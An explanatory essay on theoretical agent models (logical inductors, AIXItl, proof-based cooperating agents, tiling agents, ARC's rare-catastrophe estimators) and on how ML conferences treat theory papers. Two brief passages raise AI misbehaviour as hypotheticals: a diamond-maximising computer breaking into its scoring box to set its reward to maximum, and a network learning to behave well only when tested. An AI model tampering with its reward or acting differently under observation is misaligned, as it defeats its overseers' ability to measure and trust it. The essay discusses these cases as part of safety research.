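A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search in step 4 succeeds. The combined trader's total gain is less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, so it never reaches $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of every trader. Since the combined trader's gain is bounded, no single trader can exploit the market.

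The search also makes the algorithm useless in practice. With only ten statements and prices in steps of 1/1,024 of a dollar, there are about 10³⁰ lists of prices, and the program has to check each one against up to 1,024 combinations of true and false statements. The running time is unspecified because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices.

Doubly exponential growth comes up in a related result, which concerns how long to wait and not how long each day's computation takes. *Logical Induction* allows traders polynomial time, but this choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that the prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) alone form an inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. By those days, a polynomial-time trader has enough time to run any exponential-time strategy for step n. The days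 are soon very far apart:

| n | 2ⁿ | 2^(2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Even a computer that calculated each day's prices in a billionth of a second would take 585 years to reach the sixth of these days and about 10²² years to reach the seventh.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor, no program can calculate how long the price of each provable statement will take to pass, say, 99 cents and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. A faster algorithm would therefore not remove the uncertainty about how long to wait. Each day's prices are computable, but the prices they converge to are only limit-computable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related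 criticism that the theory provides no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

For safety, the most relevant theorems concern a reasoner's beliefs about itself. A logical inductor learns what its current beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) also proves that, in the limit, a logical inductor gives every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it. A computable process can therefore converge to beliefs at least as broad as the uncomputable ones that AIXI starts from.

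A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns a similar idea into a theory of decisions. Its agent faces a series of choices and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its own reward estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's predictions.

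Suppose an agent can take either ½ point for certain or an option that pays 1 point only if the agent's program would have chosen the certain ½. An agent that knows everything about its own program can't choose consistently, because knowing its choice would make the other option better. The bounded agent considers the hypothesis "take the certain option and expect ½", whose estimate is always correct when followed. The agent therefore has to estimate at least ½ in the long run and also earn that much, which is possible only if it almost always takes the certain option.

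Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can satisfy their conditions. They also prove that two such agents playing each other can settle into any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, these patterns include both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

### AIXItl

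Hutter gave AIXI a computable counterpart, AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computation steps to choose each action. Each program must also estimate the reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. On each turn, it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

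Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program that fits within these limits and has a short enough proof that its estimates are sound. He was addressing whether the theory of AIXI could still work with limited computing time, not a question about safety. The proof requirement is strict because it excludes even an excellent program if no proof of the allotted length exists. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent needs no such proof, since it tests estimates against experience.

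The time per step is on the order of t × 2^l. For l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each one gets a thousand steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. A hundred bits holds only about twelve letters of ordinary text, and every additional bit doubles the time. Allowing even one-kilobyte programs would make 2^l a number with more than 2,400 digits. Programs that approximate AIXI well enough to play simple games therefore don't work this way.

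### Agents that cooperate by proof

AI systems might one day read each other's source code. Could they then cooperate reliably without being open to exploitation? One simple rule is to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, but an extra space in the opponent's code would end the cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate back, so no opponent can exploit it.

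Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them differently.

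FairBot gives up points by cooperating with a program that always cooperates. A second agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

The original FairBot can't run as a program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Its action is still limit-computable, because an observer can guess "defect" and change the guess to "cooperate" if a proof turns up. For matches between agents of this family, Barasz and colleagues give a procedure that calculates the outcome without searching for proofs.

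Andrew Critch's bounded version, published in 2019, searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than k characters. Critch proved a version that accounts for proof length. Writing down k takes only about log k characters, so the proof that two of these agents cooperate grows much more slowly than k. For every sufficiently large k, the proof fits within the limit and both agents cooperate.

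This turns the theory into a program that always stops but is slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible proofs of 100 characters, and a proof about another agent's source code would be far longer. Checking a proof is quick, so most of the computation goes into finding one. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues need a reflective oracle instead of access to source code.

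| Agent | Computability | Running time | Result relevant to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, usual definition with no fixed lifespan | Not limit-computable | None | Models a reward maximiser that nothing in its environment can alter |
| AIXI, near-optimal with all rewards counted | Limit-computable | No known stopping point | Comes within any chosen margin of the best value under its prior |
| Agents with a reflective oracle | Limit-computable | No known stopping point | Converge to an approximate equilibrium, even in unknown games |
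| Embedded universal agents | Depend on a reflective oracle | None given | Can cooperate with agents they believe are similar |
| FairBot with unlimited proofs | Limit-computable | May search forever | Cooperates with other FairBots and can't be exploited |
| Logical inductor | Computable each day, limit-computable in the long run | Finite but unspecified | Learns to trust its own future beliefs |
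| AIXItl | Computable | Order of t × 2^l per step | None specific to safety; matches any program with provably sound estimates within its limits |
| FairBot limited to k characters | Computable | Exponential in k by exhaustive search | Cooperates with other bounded FairBots if k is large enough |

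## Why study an agent that no computer can run?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the study of ideal agents as "unbounded analysis", in which a researcher first works out how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and only then asks how a real machine might do it. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't solve the problem even with unlimited power doesn't yet understand it.

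His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play the game. Poe reasoned that each step of a machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the last, so a person must be hiding inside. There was a person inside, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards from the final positions, picking the best move for whichever side is to play. The program doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose, because the list includes all of them.

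No computer can finish this search. Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10¹²⁰, and a computer that checked a million a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a limited number of moves ahead and estimated who was winning at that point. It also used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the final choice. With 35 legal moves a turn, there are about 2.3 trillion positions eight turns ahead, and pruning can cut that to about 3 million at best. Getting from Shannon's solution to Deep Blue took 47 years of work, which Poe couldn't have started because he didn't have the idea of a search tree.

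### Does the chess example carry over?

Any program that works on a real computer also works on an unlimited one, so people who don't know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power don't know how to solve it in practice either. It doesn't follow that they should look for the unbounded solution first. They might find a practical program directly, just as evolution produced human brains without any theory. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* replies that building an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for building a misaligned one.

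Chess is also an easier case because its rules define winning. Shannon needed only a method of search, whereas an alignment researcher also has to define what the search is for. In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI used this difference to show what researchers can learn by assuming unlimited computing power. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If an indestructible box scored the computer's actions, the computer could search by brute force, as AIXI does, without examining the inner workings of the programs it considers. To maximise diamond itself, it would have to find the carbon atoms inside each program's model of the world, and Soares wrote that nobody knew how to do this, however fast the computer. A box that counts diamonds would not solve the problem, because if the box is breakable, the computer's best plan is to break in and set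 the score to its maximum.

One reader objected that the assumption of unlimited computing power had created this puzzle. An agent like AIXI can use a single model of the world at the finest level of detail, so it matters whether "carbon atom" appears in that model. A real system would keep several models, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them. Its designers would have to link the carbon atoms in one model to the particles in another, but the reader expected ordinary machine learning research to solve that problem. The reader worried that the assumption leads researchers to study the wrong question. Soares had told another critic that extra computing power can't make a problem harder because a program can leave it unused, which is true of the program but doesn't address this worry.

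Yudkowsky concedes that unbounded analysis is sometimes pointless. Nobody needs a theory of how an infinitely fast computer would steer a car, because working programs already steer cars. The closer people think current methods are to producing safe AI, the less use they will see in starting from AIXI, and much of the dispute depends on this judgement.

### Tiling agents

The drawback of unbounded analysis is that nobody can run the result, so errors that a test would expose go unnoticed. As a partial substitute for testing, Yudkowsky asks whether one could write the program for an unlimited computer. A definition of the best chess move as the one with the most "ideal goodness" does not meet this standard, however formal the notation.

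The researcher may also assume away the hard part of a problem or hide it in an undefined term. Yudkowsky illustrates the first mistake with tiling agents. A tiling agent builds a successor that shares its goals, and the successor does the same, like a pattern of identical tiles. One easy solution is for the agent to simulate its successor exactly and check everything it would do. But the agent must then be larger than its successor, so each generation is smaller than the last. The simulation also avoids the real difficulty of trusting a successor whose actions the agent can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky says that a paper that is too easy to write is a warning sign. His remedy is to state what the solution left out and add it to the requirements.

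The next attempt uses proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule with the same proof system. The agent knows that its successor will have proved safe every action it takes, but to approve the successor, it must infer that actions proved safe are in fact safe. Löb's theorem, which helps two FairBots cooperate, is an obstacle here. If the agent could make this inference for every action, the theorem implies it could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. A sound agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but an agent that starts with 100 levels of strength runs out of levels after 100 generations.

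Researchers worked on this problem only on paper for about nine years, and Yudkowsky considered even the best solution unsatisfactory. Logical inductors, which learn to trust their own future beliefs, later dealt with part of it.

AIXI can't represent damage to its own hardware. A researcher might try to fix this by adding a term R for the expected utility of anything that alters or destroys the agent. Nobody could write a program from the resulting formula, even though it looks complete, because nobody has said how to calculate R.

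Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought the proof-based version was a poor place to start. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem. No method works for every program, but engineers routinely prove facts about programs by choosing ones that are easy to check. An AI could do the same when it rewrites itself. It could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups, draw an arrow from one group to another wherever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second, and check the new version on the resulting diagram. Steinhardt thought people should know the existing literature or have worked on concrete instances, preferably both, before tackling such questions. The same disagreement returned in a 2016 exchange over doubly exponential running time.

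Benja Fallenstein of MIRI replied that MIRI had started with the idea of attaching a proof to each change. The obstacle was trusting the successor's proofs, not finding them. Fallenstein also asked Steinhardt to imagine a simulated human brain that makes billions of changes to itself. If careful judgement fails once in a million changes, a billion changes produce about a thousand failures. A 99 percent chance of avoiding any failure requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion, and Fallenstein knew of no way to achieve that rate without formal proof.

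That is a good reason to want proofs, but Steinhardt's diagrams also provide them. The diagrams fall short only if the AI must let its successors choose new diagrams and new standards of proof, and neither side had a working system to test how often this would be necessary. Paul Christiano, whose own theorem was part of the argument, agreed that MIRI had overstated its importance. He still thought that no formal framework captured an agent's reasoning that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality.

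### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell's alternative is to put the computer into the definition. For a machine M and an environment E, a bounded-optimal program is

p* = argmax(p) V(p, M, E),

where p ranges over the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility when M runs p in E. AIXI picks the best action, however much thought that takes. Here the search is over programs, and the time a program spends thinking counts against it.

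Suppose a planner loses 0.1 points for each second it takes. A careful planner takes 60 seconds to find a plan worth 10 points, and a quick one takes 1 second to find a plan worth 7. The careful planner scores 4 and the quick one 6.9. On a machine ten times faster, they score 9.4 and 6.99, so the careful planner is now better. We can't tell which planner is better from a theory that leaves out the machine. On this view, AIXI has a problem beyond slowness, because it never has to decide what to think about or for how long, and those decisions are a large part of intelligence.

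A bounded-optimal program always exists, because only finitely many programs fit in a machine's memory, but the definition doesn't help anyone find it. In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian made the target easier to reach by allowing the program a machine that is faster by some constant factor. For example, a program that doesn't know its deadline can run a planner for 1 second, then start again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the last finished answer. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, that answer is from the 4-second run. A machine four times as fast is therefore enough to match a planner that knew the deadline. This school aims for a program that provably does about as well as any other program on a comparable machine.

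The idea also suggests a different kind of safety theorem. Another reader of Soares's essay proposed proving that a design becomes less certain of its values, and so more cautious, at a known rate as it gains speed and memory. The usual theory of AIXI can't describe such a change, because AIXI has unlimited resources from the start.

Soares defended general theory with the example of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Their builders could have said that reasoning under uncertainty would always be a collection of special cases. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of such rules. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the essay, answered that these models took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks eventually displaced expert systems almost everywhere else. Pearl is also an awkward example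 for defenders of unbounded analysis, because he developed efficient algorithms for some kinds of graph as well as the theory.

Assuming unlimited computing power is easiest to justify in impossibility results, because if even an unlimited agent can't do something, no real machine can. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi considers a group of people and AI systems who must approximately agree on a list of objectives. When either the group or the list is large enough, they need a minimum amount of communication, however intelligent they are. The UK AI Security Institute is looking for both impossibility results and positive guarantees. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda is about when people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise stronger ones.

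### From Gold to Valiant

Learning theory has already been through a similar change. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees examples one at a time and guesses a rule after each. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right rule. As with a limit-computable function, there may be no way to tell when this has happened. With labelled examples, a simple method is to list all the rules and always guess the first one that fits every example so far.

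Gold's definition was precise enough to show that some things can't be learned. Suppose the learner sees only members of an unknown set, which could be any finite set of strings or one particular infinite set. To succeed on the infinite set, the learner must guess that set after finitely many examples. But those examples might be all the members of a finite set, so the learner can't succeed on every possibility.

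In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave a definition with a time limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples, in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Suppose a mushroom is edible if it gives the right answers to some of 20 yes-or-no questions. Each question can require a yes, require a no or be irrelevant, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. Working down Gold's list could take billions of checks. A faster learner starts by demanding both answers to every question and crosses out each demand that an edible mushroom contradicts. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of random examples it needs is at most

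(1/ε)(ln 3²⁰ + ln(1/δ)) ≈ 10 × (22 + 3) = 250.

Valiant's theory became the basis of much of the field, including boosting, a widely used method for combining weak predictors into a strong one. This supports Russell's side, because Valiant made a different set of problems solvable by dropping the demand for an exact answer, not by speeding up Gold's learner. It isn't obvious that Valiant needed Gold's work, though defenders of unbounded analysis can point out that it came first. Polynomial-time theory has its own gap with practice, since finding the neural network that best fits a set of examples is intractable in the worst case, yet training usually works.

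### Efficient guarantees for general agents

Vanessa Kosoy tries to apply the standards of learning theory to agents as general as AIXI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) starts from AIXI and lists five problems to solve, putting its need for unlimited computation first. She wants a limit on the agent's regret in every environment it might face, whereas AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior.

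No agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments. Suppose one button leads to a reward of +1 forever and another to −1 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever the agent does, it fails permanently in one of the two possible worlds. Even without such traps, a simple environment can take a long time to learn. If the agent earns reward only by entering a 20-bit password, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average, though 20 bits are enough to describe what it has to learn.

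Limiting the running time of the programs in AIXI's prior usually gives an agent that is computable but still intractable, so the theory has to cover fewer environments. Efficient learners exist for MDPs with few states, but ten objects with ten states each already have 10 billion combinations. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" prior, which would favour simple environments, cover a wide range of them and still allow efficient learning. One candidate builds large environments from separate parts and from processes that run at different speeds, which allows the best policy to be found in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description.

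Kosoy would introduce efficiency requirements in stages. She would first establish how much data an agent needs, then allow it time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and only later require time polynomial in the length of their descriptions. The last step is a big one because the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with description length, as it does with AIXItl.

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) belongs to the early stage. It studies learners that may predict several labels at once, and proves that the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N. These bounds don't cover computing time.

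Another part of the programme deals with environments too complex for the agent to model fully. A hypothesis might specify that every second coin lands heads but leave the others unspecified, and the agent then prepares for the worst case for those. *Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory* presents regret bounds that Kosoy and Alexander Appel proved for such agents. The algorithm behind the bounds forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does.

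Kosoy aims to prove that, given reasonable assumptions about the world, an AI system will reliably learn its user's values and act on them. She is fairly optimistic about succeeding, but wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained.

### Estimators that have to beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has chosen a target it can test sooner. It wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the catastrophes, which fails when they are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply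 the results.

ARC conjectures that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For any tolerance ε, the estimator should take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's first version had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version requires the same explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network.

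The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that its estimates never rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, we estimate from a rough argument that its average output is 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation of the outputs would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. This caution makes sense if a network might have learned to behave well only when tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. Michael Winer of ARC admits that nobody there has a clear definition of "mechanistic". Yudkowsky warned about this danger of hiding the hard part in an undefined term, but ARC can still test each estimator's speed and accuracy.

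*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) carries out such a test. An MLP is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method calculates how the distribution of random inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. For example, if a unit outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide random network, the inputs to later units also nearly follow bell curves, and the algorithm tracks the most important deviations.

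For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error ε, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time on the order of n/ε², where n is the number of units per layer, while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers units whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used the standard kind described above. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. Its running time was often longer because the researchers hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

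The method dates from 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that deciding to compete with sampling led to the details that made the method accurate. This is good evidence for Steinhardt's view that theorists need concrete instances, although ARC had the general idea before it started comparing the method with sampling.

The networks in these experiments had random weights. Training can create patterns that the algorithm doesn't account for, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find and describe them in general. ARC would succeed if it could estimate the risk of catastrophe in a trained network well enough to remove that risk through training. Winer says good examples in simple models of computation would be a major step towards this, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

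## How much do machine learning venues reward experiments in general?

Most referees of formal safety papers mostly work on other kinds of machine learning paper. If they mark down every paper without experiments, the rejection of a safety theorem is evidence about machine learning as a whole, not about safety theory. Testing the acceptance hypothesis therefore requires a base rate, ideally the acceptance rates of papers with and without experiments across the field. The evidence is indirect and comes from reviewing rules, the text of papers and reviews, acceptance rates by topic, and two experiments on the reviewing process.

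### What the conferences ask of reviewers

The written rules of the three big conferences all allow purely theoretical papers. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers consider whether a paper supports its claims well, through either theoretical analysis or experimental results. ICML has the same rule for 2026, and adds that proofs should be correct and rest on reasonable assumptions, and that experiments should be well designed. ICLR tells its 2026 reviewers that a paper doesn't have to beat the best existing methods. Reviewers may ask only for limited extra experiments that help confirm results already in the paper.

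The scoring scales are less neutral. In the 2025 NeurIPS scale, a clear "accept" requires "good-to-excellent evaluation", the example weakness for a borderline paper is "limited evaluation", and the example reasons to reject include "weak evaluation". ICML's 2026 scale is nearly identical. Machine learning researchers usually take "evaluation" to mean tests on data, and neither scale has guidance on how it applies to a theorem. Reviewers following the rules could therefore disagree about whether a paper with a proof has excellent evaluation or none.

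ICLR also gives reviewers two sample reviews, both of papers on new reinforcement learning algorithms. The favourable reviewer questions a step in a proof and whether two theorems are new, then makes four requests about the experiments. The unfavourable reviewer asks eleven questions about how the authors ran their experiments and complains that they don't prove their method sound. Both reviewers wanted theory and experiments, though that is natural for a paper whose main contribution is an algorithm.

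NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist. In NeurIPS's *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, authors with theoretical results must say whether the paper states all the assumptions and includes complete proofs. The 2021 version also had questions about code, error bars and computing resources, but only for authors who ran experiments. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

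The rules became much more explicit in 2026, and NeurIPS (2026) now asks main-track authors to choose a contribution type, one of which is Theory. It tells reviewers of Theory papers that "Empirical validation is not necessary" and that they shouldn't penalise a paper for lacking experiments. Reviewers should focus on whether the proofs are correct and the assumptions appropriate, and they can credit a new mathematical framework as well as progress on a known problem. The definition of the assistance game would have fitted this description well.

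Another new type, Negative Results, covers proofs that something can't be done. One of the NeurIPS examples is a 2017 paper on why risk scores can't satisfy several standards of fairness at once. It is hard to qualify for this type because the result must contradict a belief widely held in the field. A proof that AIXI is not limit-computable might not qualify, since few machine learning researchers have an opinion about AIXI.

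Organisers rarely forbid things that nobody does, so the new rule is some evidence that reviewers had been marking theory down, though it doesn't show how often. It also came ten years after NIPS accepted the assistance game paper, so it can't show what that paper's referees thought they should reward.

COLT, by contrast, focuses primarily on theory. Under its 2026 *Call for Papers*, authors are "welcome to support their analysis with relevant experimental results", but they must include every proof and give enough detail in the main text to convince reviewers of the paper's merits. Papers must be about machine learning theory, which for COLT includes topics in reinforcement learning, causality and game theory. Theorists who expect trouble at NeurIPS can submit to COLT instead, so the theory papers that reach NeurIPS are an unrepresentative sample.

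Under COLT's 2026 rules, authors may use language models for mathematics and are encouraged to mention any unusual contribution from the model, such as an imaginative proof. They remain responsible for its correctness, which they can demonstrate by rewriting the analysis in a form suitable for the conference. The rules don't cover computer-checked proofs, and the language model policy in COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 reads only "Coming soon". A proof checker could do much of the work of confirming that a theorem is correct, and NeurIPS calls correctness the primary criterion for theory. Referees would still have to decide whether the assumptions are appropriate and whether the theorem matters, which are the harder questions for work on ideal agents.

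### What influential papers emphasise

Authors write for referees, so their papers offer clues about what they think referees want. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each one, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. This produced more than 3,500 annotated sentences. The six most common values were:

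| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

This list has no value specific to theory, and its categories don't separate experiments from theorems, so it doesn't show that nearly all influential papers succeed through experiments. One of the randomly chosen examples of "performance" begins "We prove that" and reports that a simple training procedure achieves high accuracy. An example of "efficiency" is an exact algorithm for a calculation about neural networks. The figure for quantitative evidence is more relevant to the acceptance hypothesis. By that figure, 15 highly cited papers didn't appeal to such evidence in the sections that Birhane and colleagues read.

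The larger problem is that the study included only accepted papers. If 96 percent of rejected papers also stressed performance, stressing it made no difference to acceptance. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers to study the field's values in depth, and they warn against treating them as a random sample. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about sentences. Their agreement on which values each paper contained was only moderate after a correction for chance, though they agreed well on the relative frequency of the values.

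### What reviewers complain about

Studies of reviews give more direct evidence of referees' reasons. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) sorts each complaint in a review into one of 17 categories. Five concern experiments or their results: missing comparisons, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), narrow scope, poor statistics and weak results. Two concern theory, namely errors and unjustified assumptions. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) groups outdated baselines (existing methods that the new one should beat), unfair comparisons and unimpressive scores under "Experiment". These categories show which complaints the researchers thought worth distinguishing, but not how often reviewers make them.

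*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses found by human reviewers and language models into 14 themes, at least five of which were about experiments. But weaknesses in theoretical analysis seem to have been among the most frequent themes overall. Poor comparison with baselines was particularly common in language models' reviews, while complaints about missing analysis of computing costs were more characteristic of human reviewers. A checklist of reviewers' habits in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes insufficient experiments, but describes a perceived lack of novelty as one of the most common reasons for rejection.

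Reviewers clearly complain about experiments a lot, but most of these complaints are about papers that already have some. A reviewer who asks for another baseline would not necessarily reject a theorem for having no experiment. To find out whether reviewers penalise theory papers in this way, someone would have to look only at those papers, count how many reviewers objected to the absence of experiments, and compare the decisions.

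### How theory-heavy topics fare

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving an acceptance rate for theory. It groups 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 by topic. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4 percent, ranging from 18.3 percent for papers on recognition to 46.0 percent for papers on radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images.

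Two of the topics, gradient descent and bandits, attract a lot of mathematical work. Gradient descent is the standard method of training neural networks. Bandits are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards.

| Topic | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 | Papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 36.4% | 34.9% | 275 |
| Bandits | 34.3% | 32.9% | 76 |
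| Graph neural networks | 28.6% | 19.8% | 444 |
| Convolutional networks | 20.6% | 16.1% | 168 |

So ICLR doesn't seem hostile to mathematical topics. This is weak evidence about papers without experiments, because plenty of papers on bandits and gradient descent include experiments. The sample is also only 76 papers, so a rate of 32.9 percent is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 23 to 44 percent.

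Xu and colleagues also found that papers with the same score can have different acceptance rates depending on their topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6 percent and the five least successful 6.6 percent. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. Some of the difference may be justified, since one community's reviewers may be stricter than another's. Still, a theory paper and an empirical paper that both score 5 may not have impressed their referees equally.

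### Mathematics added to impress

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that authors pad their papers with theorems, which they would have no reason to do if referees cared only about experiments. (Steinhardt also criticised MIRI's work on tiling agents.) Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague explained, without defending the practice, that equations tend to persuade reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher.

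One symptom of what Lipton and Steinhardt call "mathiness" is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claim. Steinhardt offers an example from his own work. Another is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It included a theorem about convex problems, which are much simpler than the problems Adam was mainly designed for, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. The error did little harm to Adam's reputation because the method worked well in practice.

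This is evidence that referees reward mathematics, but mostly when it accompanies experiments. In the same essay, Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers may feel obliged to accept a paper with strong experimental results. They say the typical conference paper takes a problem, presents an algorithm or analysis, and reports experiments. They add that neither algorithms nor experiments are enough to settle whether the problem was worth posing, which is often what a foundational safety paper is about. They present their account of the causes as speculation and give no measurements, so the essay can't show how large the reward for equations is.

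Papers that contain both a theorem and an experiment, such as the assistance game paper, complicate the acceptance hypothesis because their acceptance doesn't show which of the two persuaded the referees.

### Two committees, one paper

Even a perfect record of decisions would reflect a great deal of chance. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

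| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the conference with new referees would have changed about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Excluding them raises the rate to 27 percent. Some of the disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers responsible for the disputed papers, 48 percent of the responses described the paper as borderline.

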